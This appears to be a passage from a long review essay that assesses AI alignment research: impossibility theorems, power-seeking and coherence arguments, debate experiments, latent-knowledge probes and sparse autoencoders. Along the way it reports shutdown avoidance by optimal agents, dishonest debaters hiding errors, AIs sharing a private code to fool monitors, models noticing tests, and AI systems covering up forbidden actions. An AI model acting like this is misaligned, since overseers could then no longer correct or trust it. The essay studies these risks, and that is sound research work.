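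A more practical objection is that nobody assembles a modern AI system from verified parts. Developers train a system and then have to decide whether to trust the result, which looks more like the arbitrary program in Rice's theorem. But they can reject anything they can't verify. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and never approves an unsafe program or rejects a safe one. It permits a checker that approves only what it can prove safe, like the gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's second workaround. Such a checker might reject every large neural network, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish whether it would.

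In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose relying on this kind of checker. Under their plan, even an inscrutable AI would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and simple software would check the proof. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence). Rice's theorem is no obstacle to the plan. However, the plan assumes that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them, which is plausible for a computer chip but much less so for a society.

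*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so some safe AIs have no safety proof within it. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the formal system and does harm if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is safe. The system can't prove this, but a slightly stronger one can. The result shows that such programs exist, but not whether a particular useful AI is one of them.

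*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* makes a similar jump from Gödel's and Turing's results to the conclusion that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a language that can express unpredictable programs can also express predictable ones, as CSER's one-line example shows.

### Nayebi's lower bounds

The most careful of the recent general results, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), measures the resources agents need to reach agreement. The paper considers *N* agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on *M* objectives, each with up to *D* possible states of the world. The agents exchange messages until their estimates for every objective differ by at most ε, with a probability of failure no greater than δ.

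Scott Aaronson showed that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages to approximately agree, regardless of the number of states, *D*. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs because people and AIs can't count on having them. For two agents and one objective, his protocol takes on the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, which makes *D* far larger than the other term.

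The lower bounds matter because a slow protocol might only mean that nobody has found a faster one. In the worst case, any protocol must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to *MN*² log(1/ε). For a broad class of protocols, this number also grows with *D*. Nayebi concludes that the number of tasks, agents and states intrinsically constrains alignment, even when everyone is rational and wants to cooperate.

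The bounds support a recommendation to align AI with a few important values first, which is how Nayebi uses them in his work on corrigibility, but they don't show that alignment is impossible. Ignoring constant factors, two agents with a million separate values and a tolerance of 1% would need about 27 million bits by the first bound. That is roughly three megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The first bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of values is astronomical, for example if people had a separate value for every state of the world. The bounds involving *D* are more worrying, but they cover objectives that can treat every state differently, and human values presumably have more structure than that.

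### "No Certificate for Alignment"

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no one could know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned if the definition of alignment covers unlimited inputs. The argument relies on two theorems about a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

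According to the first theorem, a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this restates Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models are not such systems, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. For them, the argument relies on a proof by Katz and colleagues that checking certain properties of simple neural networks is NP-complete, which means no tractable method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Agarwal extends this result to every non-trivial property. That is too broad, because whether a network answers a particular question correctly is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by running the network once.

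The second theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The proof is that such a verifier has time for only finitely many tests, and some misaligned system will always pass the same tests as an aligned one. This assumes, without stating so, that the verifier learns about the system only by testing it, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a number θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that has the system can read θ directly. Even a verifier limited to testing could settle every case except θ = 0.05 with a single test at the input 0.05. The proof avoids this by assuming that all the tests happen to fall elsewhere.

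So the second theorem describes a real limit on testing from outside, but not on verifiers that inspect a model's internals. The main result, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, already follows from the first theorem for the properties that Katz and colleagues covered. It doesn't settle Agarwal's opening question, because a verifier that fails on some systems may succeed on the one people want to use. Agarwal lists existing tools that certify networks over limited sets of inputs.

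### Harm that never reaches zero

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider a fine-tuned language model with a safety filter. They assume that fine-tuning makes harmful outputs less likely but never makes any output impossible, and that the filter can query the model at most *q* times per prompt. They state that, under these assumptions, the rate of harmful outputs stays above some positive number *c*, which depends on *q*.

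As worded, this claim is false for some such filters, since a filter could ignore the model and always return the same polite refusal. It holds if the filter has to return one of the model's own outputs, but the minimum can then be very small. If one output in ten is harmful and the filter recognizes harm perfectly, it returns a harmful output only when all its samples are harmful. With 16 independent samples, that happens once in 10¹⁶ prompts.

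The assumption about fine-tuning is easy to satisfy, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but many deployed systems break it by excluding very unlikely words when they generate text. Dutt and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require changing what a model can represent. The proposition doesn't support this by itself, because it shows only that the rate is above zero. That rate could be one in ten or one in a quadrillion, depending on the model and the filter, and people would have to measure it.

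### Two papers by Jasper Yao

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes stronger claims in its second version than in its first. The first version has four main theorems, mostly about how hard it is to verify that an AI is safe. The second says that alignment through machine learning rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction" and presents five "pillars of impossibility" as an "airtight case". It calls safety-critical AI a logical impossibility, but keeps a sentence from the first version that says "This is not a declaration of impossibility".

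The supposed contradiction is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but making it safe would require examples that cover them all. The same argument would show that a network can't learn to recognize cats. Learning systems generalize from incomplete examples, sometimes badly, and how badly is an empirical question.

One part of Yao's argument is a sound proof that verifying that a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This means that a single bad input proves a system unsafe, but there is probably no fast general way to prove one safe. For the proof, Yao builds a system that is safe exactly when a given logical formula is true for every input. Yao's extension of the result to systems allowed a small failure rate is problematic. With inputs of *m* bits, the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, yet Yao argues that society will demand a failure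 rate of one in a billion and that this falls within the intractable range for complex systems.

The opposite is true, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as systems take longer inputs. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Yao's better reason for caring about the worst case is that random tests could still miss a rare failure that an attacker, or the AI itself, would search for.

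The geometric pillar is false. It states that the set of safe networks has zero volume among all networks, so training would never find one. But Yao measures safety by a margin that changes continuously with the network's weights. If one network is safe by more than the minimum margin, every network close enough to it is also safe, and together they fill a positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn simple systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if the safe set had zero volume, the expected number would have been zero.

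*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), published later the same year, goes further still, with a main theorem stating that any useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a class of networks that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough size. In the key step, Yao attributes to the mathematician Hassler Whitney a theorem that almost every smooth function is packed with singularities, points where its behaviour changes abruptly.

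Whitney's work supports the opposite conclusion. He showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has only two kinds of singularity, folds and cusps. The folds lie along curves and the cusps are isolated points, so most of the plane has neither. A singularity is also not a catastrophe in any practical sense, since a sheet of paper can be folded without harm. A second gap in the argument is that a class of networks may be able to imitate badly behaved functions without any particular network doing so. The class also contains a network that always gives the same harmless answer. These gaps leave the corollaries without support, including the claims that any AI able to solve alignment must itself be unaligned and that complete interpretability is self-defeating.

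### Power-seeking in optimal policies

Other theorems are cited as evidence that advanced AI is dangerous by default. The best known is from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 conference paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They studied agents that move between states of a simple, fully known world and collect a reward in each. They defined the power of a state as the average reward an agent could obtain from there across many possible reward functions, which roughly measures how many different goals the agent could achieve from that state.

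If an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and choose one of nine other final states, and the ten states are assigned rewards at random, each is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore optimal for 90% of reward assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, differing only in how the states are labelled, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with very few options, so most reward functions in such worlds give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

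The theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is correct, and it made precise an old informal argument that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. People then cited it as evidence about the AI systems that companies would build, but it doesn't describe those systems. It covers optimal agents, while trained systems are far from optimal and may not pursue the reward they were trained on. It also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. For example, a designer could give shutdown the highest reward, and the optimal agent would then shut down.

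The 90% figure also depends on the agent being able to choose which of the nine states follows. If the state were random instead, the agent would compare the reward for shutdown with the average of the nine other rewards. With rewards drawn from a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, it would prefer to stay on only half the time.

Turner himself sharply criticized how people used his work. In a 2024 essay, *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people about the behaviour to expect from reinforcement learning. But when a reader asked about a 2022 sequel, written with Prasad Tadepalli, he said he still endorsed it. The sequel replaces the assumption that agents choose perfectly with the weaker condition that changing an agent's goal can redirect what it does in enough different ways.

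Two philosophers examined whether the theorems support predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, objected that power in the formal sense falls far short of the power to disempower humanity. An agent that keeps several options open in a video game is seeking power by the formal definition, but this is no cause for concern. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asked what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive, and concluded that his results at best weakly support the prediction of an existential catastrophe.

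Neither critic showed that trained systems won't seek power, and others have tried to show that they are likely to. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that many goals are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They proved that an agent that learns one of these goals at random is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result comes closer to describing trained systems, but it depends heavily on the randomness assumption. Training might strongly favour some of those goals over others, which could make shutdown avoidance more or less likely.

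### Do coherence theorems force agents to maximize utility?

A second argument for danger begins with rationality in general. Suppose an agent prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. A trader can keep offering it these swaps until it has no money left. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued that capable agents will get rid of such weaknesses, and that an agent without them must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. They often called the results behind this claim coherence theorems. Since a utility maximizer has reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, the argument seemed to show that capable AI would be dangerous under almost any design.

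In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that even if every capable agent maximized expected utility, this alone wouldn't imply that they pursued goals in the world. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards twitching. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence could still push agents towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the one Shah criticized.

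In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Thornley argued that none of the theorems people usually cite shows what they cite it for. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The theorem doesn't involve exploitation, and it assumes completeness instead of deriving it.

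A trader might be able to exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. The person in the earlier example, who has no preference between nursing and music, might swap a nursing job for a music job, then swap that for a nursing job that pays ten dollars less than the first, and so end up worse off. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule refuses the second swap, and its preferences can stay incomplete.

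The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had argued for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), using the premise that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this premise because the agent considers a job no longer on offer. Thornley saw nothing irrational in that. The dispute is therefore about whether rational agents may consider their own past choices, and it is hard to see how a theorem could decide it.

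Wentworth and Lorell gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a veto. The members could often all expect to gain by agreeing in advance to accept some trades they would otherwise veto. Such agreements fill in the missing preferences, so the agent tends towards maximizing utility. Sami Petersen answered later that year with a formal proof that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid self-defeating plans by following a suitable rule while keeping its preferences incomplete.

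The replies make a weaker claim than the original. An agent may have some incentive to complete its preferences, but only if it can make and keep the right agreements, and nobody has proved that every capable agent must complete them. Whether agents do so matters beyond the argument for danger, because Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown relies on incomplete preferences.

### How researchers treated the two groups

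Critics examined the theorems cited as evidence of danger more thoroughly than the general impossibility theorems. Turner's paper had appeared at a leading conference, and the coherence argument had been a standard part of the case for AI risk for years. Critics discussed both in detail, in philosophy journals and on the forums where supporters of the arguments read them. They found no error in the proofs and objected mainly to what the theorems were taken to imply about real systems. Turner himself publicly supported the narrower reading of his work.

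For the general impossibility theorems, the central correction came early but had less effect. CSER answered the argument from arbitrary programs in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, and Melo and colleagues included that answer in their own paper. In 2026, Agarwal and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* still drew broad conclusions from Rice's theorem.

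Some later writers use these papers selectively. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Agarwal and Yao to support a pessimistic thesis. The only result he takes from *The Alignment Trap* is coNP-completeness, which is the sound one. He adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He repeats Agarwal's two theorems without mentioning that the second assumes a verifier limited to outside tests.

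The difference is more likely due to prominence than to the field being harder on alarming results, since discouraging results are also bad news for anyone hoping for safe AI. Turner's theorem mattered to many people's views about risk, so a philosopher had good reason to examine its limits, whereas people may have little reason to refute a false theorem in an independent researcher's preprint.

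## Experiments that tested the theoretical promises

Theorems about debate assume capable debaters and a judge who makes only limited errors. Several groups have run experiments to test whether people and language models come close enough to meeting these assumptions. Other groups have tried to read what a model knows from its internal activity, as ELK requires, and have compared their tools with simpler ones. Many of the results were disappointing, but some of the debate trials could hardly have detected the problem that worried the theorists most.

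### Debate trials with human and AI judges

Most debate trials use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Only the debaters have read the passage, so the judge stands in for a person overseeing a better-informed AI.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who had not read the full passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, although short extracts that people had picked from the passage did help. A second trial that year added a round of counter-arguments, but this did not help readers either.

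Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their human debaters exchanged arguments with each other and the judge, and could reveal short quotations from the passage. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The team traced 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of those in consultancy to experts who obscured the evidence. More skilled experts should therefore make debate better and consultancy worse.

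*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), used language models as debaters. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debates and 48% without arguments. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

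Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, adding mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. All the judges were language models. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the passage, but the results of this comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

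The results conflict partly because papers compare debate with different baselines. Half the consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge would be right only half the time by believing all of them. Debate can easily exceed that accuracy without improving on a judge who works alone. A paper that compares debate only with consultancy may therefore report a success where one that compares it with a judge working alone would report no benefit.

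The judge's access to information probably explains more. A judge who has not read a story knows almost nothing about it, so a genuine quotation is useful no matter who supplies it. Quotations may account for much of the 28-point gain in the trial by Khan and colleagues, where the comparison group saw no text at all. Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped and arguments did not, which is consistent with this. But quotations can't account for the ten-point gap that Michael and colleagues found, because their consultants could quote too.

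Debate theory mostly concerns a judge with a different handicap, one who could in principle check every step but lacks the time or skill to check them all. In mathematics and coding tasks, which resemble this situation more closely than reading tasks do, debate has shown no consistent advantage over a judge working alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They measured how well models of different strengths played four oversight games, and used the results to model a chain of trusted AIs, each overseeing a stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the weaker player an expected score of about 9%, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code. Debate did best of the four games, but it still failed nearly half the time,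 which is far from a safety guarantee.

### How a weak test can hide a known flaw

None of these trials settles how common obfuscated arguments are. Irving complained that later experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists.

Sample size is part of this. Suppose hidden errors affect only a few questions and lower the judge's accuracy from 90% to 88%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance threshold would need about 3,800 debates in which such errors were possible and 3,800 in which they were not, which is a lot for human judges.

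Running more debates won't reveal obfuscated arguments if the task leaves no room for them. A dishonest debater needs a question that no single quotation can settle, a long argument, and enough skill to hide an error where nobody can locate it. A question about a short story leaves little room for this, so researchers could run a million such debates, find no obfuscated argument, and learn almost nothing about how debate would work on research-level mathematics.

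A good average can also conceal the problem. Suppose judges working alone are right 70% of the time, and debate raises this to 85% on 95% of the questions. On the other 5%, a debater can hide an error, and accuracy falls to 10%. Overall accuracy would be about 81%, a gain of 11 points. But rewarding debaters for winning during training encourages them to use the kind of argument that works on the 5%.

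Beth Barnes, who had run the 2020 experiments with Christiano, wanted researchers to ask instead whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. She preferred well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Aiming for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline requires many examples, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. Irving agreed that the higher standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

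Better questions would also help. Researchers discussing how to test the prover-estimator protocol have suggested asking whether a textbook uses theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*, and showing the textbook's proof only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof. The judge would then have no decisive error to find and would have to weigh arguments about which proof is more natural.

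### Training models in the prover-estimator game

In June 2026, Guan and Hou reported in *When Debate Fails* what they describe as the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They had a practical reason to expect difficulty, because the theory establishes what happens when both debaters play well, but not whether ordinary training will get them to play well.

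Guan and Hou trained two separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, as the debaters. Each debate began with a claim that a certain answer to a QuALITY question was correct. The prover then split this claim into subclaims. When a subclaim was simple enough, commercial language models checked it several times in place of the human judge, and the result was decided by majority vote.

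Training ran for up to 100 iterations. After each one, the researchers adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times. They rewarded it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers, and penalized it for drifting far from the original model.

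Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model was almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou wrote that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator kept answering close to 0.5. An eight-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 iterations and also showed no clear learning.

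In Guan and Hou's measurements, the prover barely moved from its starting point, which is a failure to learn rather than evidence that the game rewards bad behaviour. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or fall into equilibria that convey no information. A prover that discovered such a strategy should have moved further and earned more reward.

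The experiment therefore tests one implementation and leaves the theorem untouched. The theory's conditions were far from met:

| What the theory needs | What the experiment had |
|---|---|
| An estimator that responds well to the prover's strategy | Accuracy of about 60%, with no steady improvement |
| Subclaims that support the main claim in a stable way | Subclaims that drifted away from it |
| Reliable judgement of the final claim | Noisy verdicts from other language models |
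| A prover that pursues its reward competently | A prover that hardly changed |

The payoffs also differed: the estimator learned from separate verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas the theorem's payoffs depend on conflicts between the estimator's successive estimates. This doesn't make the trial unfair, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not asked for an exact copy. Guan and Hou followed all of their advice to experimenters, which was to give the debaters different roles, have one state explicit probabilities, and update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

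Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the framework. They argue that the failure is structural and not merely due to small models, but their evidence for this is weaker. Small models, noisy rewards, few updates and a penalty for changing would together produce much the same flat lines even if the game's incentives were perfect. A useful control would be to train the same prover on an easy, noise-free reward to see whether it could learn at all.

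The experiment also did not measure obfuscation. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They propose working up to such arguments in stages, starting with claims that software can check, so that the rewards are reliable. The estimator would then train alone until its probabilities were accurate, and only then be paired with a prover that was also learning. Tests with deep arguments and hidden errors would come last.

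### Looking for knowledge without labels

A different approach is to look for the answer inside the model instead of using debate. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. If some pattern in these numbers tracks whether the model treats a statement as true, a simple detector could find it. The obstacle, which ARC described in its story about the diamond, is that people can't label examples whose answers they don't know.

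Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and creates two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A detector assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Exactly one version is true, so the method looks for a detector that minimizes

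(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term rules out the trivial solution of assigning every answer a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to supply correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

But many other features share this structure. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a detector could give the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a banana, and reverse them whenever it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms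 of the formula are zero and this detector scores as well as one that has found the truth.

A proof that bad solutions exist doesn't show whether training will find them, so the team tested this. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the method tended to learn which word was present instead of whether the review was favourable. In another test, the text included the opinion of a fictional person called Alice, and the method could end up detecting her opinion.

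The Alice result is a particular problem for ELK, where the main difficulty is separating what a model knows from what some person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expected the same ambiguity to affect future methods that rely on consistency alone. Their result removes the hope that consistency could replace correct labels, but it does not show that models lack internal knowledge or that detectors trained on correct labels fail.

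### Sparse autoencoders and a simple baseline

Sparse autoencoders were a more ambitious attempt to make activations readable. Many researchers believed that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, an idea they call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. From an activation vector *x* it computes a much longer list *f* of "latents", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. Training minimizes

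‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of latents in use)

where λ sets how strongly to discourage the use of many latents at once. The hope was that each latent would correspond to one concept a person could recognize, such as violence or a question mark.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so researchers could not check directly whether sparse autoencoders found them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which a good sparse autoencoder ought to help, and chose detecting when a user wants something harmful. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the probe to pick up accidental features of its training data, so a detector that used only a few meaningful latents should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

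The team trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Others combined alarming text with a harmless request, such as to repeat the text in capital letters. The activations came from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

Smith and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to excel. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

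Another test showed that the autoencoders were losing information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *x̂* instead of the originals. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe, so it would put roughly five pairs in a hundred in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the ordinary probe.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. That made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

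Smith and colleagues also found a weakness in the popular practice of scoring autoencoders by averaging how easily people or models can explain each latent. In an extreme case, almost all the latents could detect rare pairs of words while only a few unintelligible ones rebuilt the activations, and the average score would still be excellent. They recommended also weighting each latent by how often it is active.

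Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared detectors more broadly at about the same time, including cases with little data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples and unfamiliar inputs. Autoencoders again showed little advantage, and simple methods gave similar results even for finding accidental patterns in datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising early results repeatedly misled them and disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also say they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their conclusion more credible, because people who want a method to succeed are more likely to stop at the promising result.

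### Disagreement about what had failed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing test. He argued that the experiment tested whether a detector generalizes better to unfamiliar prompts when it relies on a small number of sensible concepts, and that this idea could be false even with a perfect autoencoder. He thought that when a method that involves no interpretation does just as well, people should usually lower their expectations for interpretability as a whole.

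The DeepMind team replied that the probing test was only one reason it had changed its mind. Several other practical uses had also failed, known defects were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find a use for them.

Another reader in the same thread pointed out that a linear probe is built to find a concept people have already defined, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts. The model's concept of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. Predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request, might be a better test of whether the autoencoder has found the model's version.

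These objections limit what the result shows. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the model has no compact concept of harmful intent or their autoencoders had failed to find it. They were also less sure than before that even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. But in either case, the linear probe is the better choice for someone who needs to detect harmful requests, and it takes much less compute.

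### What the laboratories gave up and what they kept

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind stopped prioritizing research on improving sparse autoencoders. The team kept them as a tool for exploring data and puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to this research if someone made progress on its main problems. It planned to study how models change during training, how deliberately deceptive test models work, and how to interpret models that reason at length.

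By December 2025 the change had broadened. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and judge its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from a competitor, Anthropic, which had used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested.

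Anthropic made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

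Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence of failure than DeepMind's because it reports a choice of priorities rather than a controlled comparison. Several of Lindsey's reasons concern new demands on the team. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. A team could change direction for these reasons even if its earlier programme were going well.

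The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize, and still aims to read their internal activity. Lindsey reports that translating this activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kantamneni had co-written the critical study of sparse autoencoders a year earlier. The method uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed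 cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

ARC's counterexample from its 2022 prize contest, in which two AIs communicate through a private code, applies here almost unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings with other methods. When AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods. Sparse autoencoders had failed this kind of comparison, though success on it does not rule out a private code in other cases.

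Some researchers still defend the older ambition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. In an early image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and weak research tools. With later improvements to the design, but the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He believes the same is true of large language models. If so, researchers can study the neurons directly and never needed autoencoders to untangle them. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if it is right, researchers would still have to explain how millions of intelligible neurons combine to produce a decision.

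## How often proposals fail and how the failures are cited

Debate, sparse autoencoders and the shutdown theorems are only a few well-known cases, so they can't show how often alignment proposals fail in general. Measuring the failure rate would require a list of every proposal with an assessment of each, and nobody appears to have published one.

The closest thing to a measure of how often proposals fail is an annual survey by Arb Research, whose third review of technical AI safety appeared in December 2025. The team collected more than 3,000 links, kept 700 to 800 of them and sorted them into about 70 research agendas, spending only about two hours on each agenda. They recorded whether people were still working on each one, which doesn't show whether the ideas held up. They also looked for published criticism, but found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and thought they had probably missed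 many.

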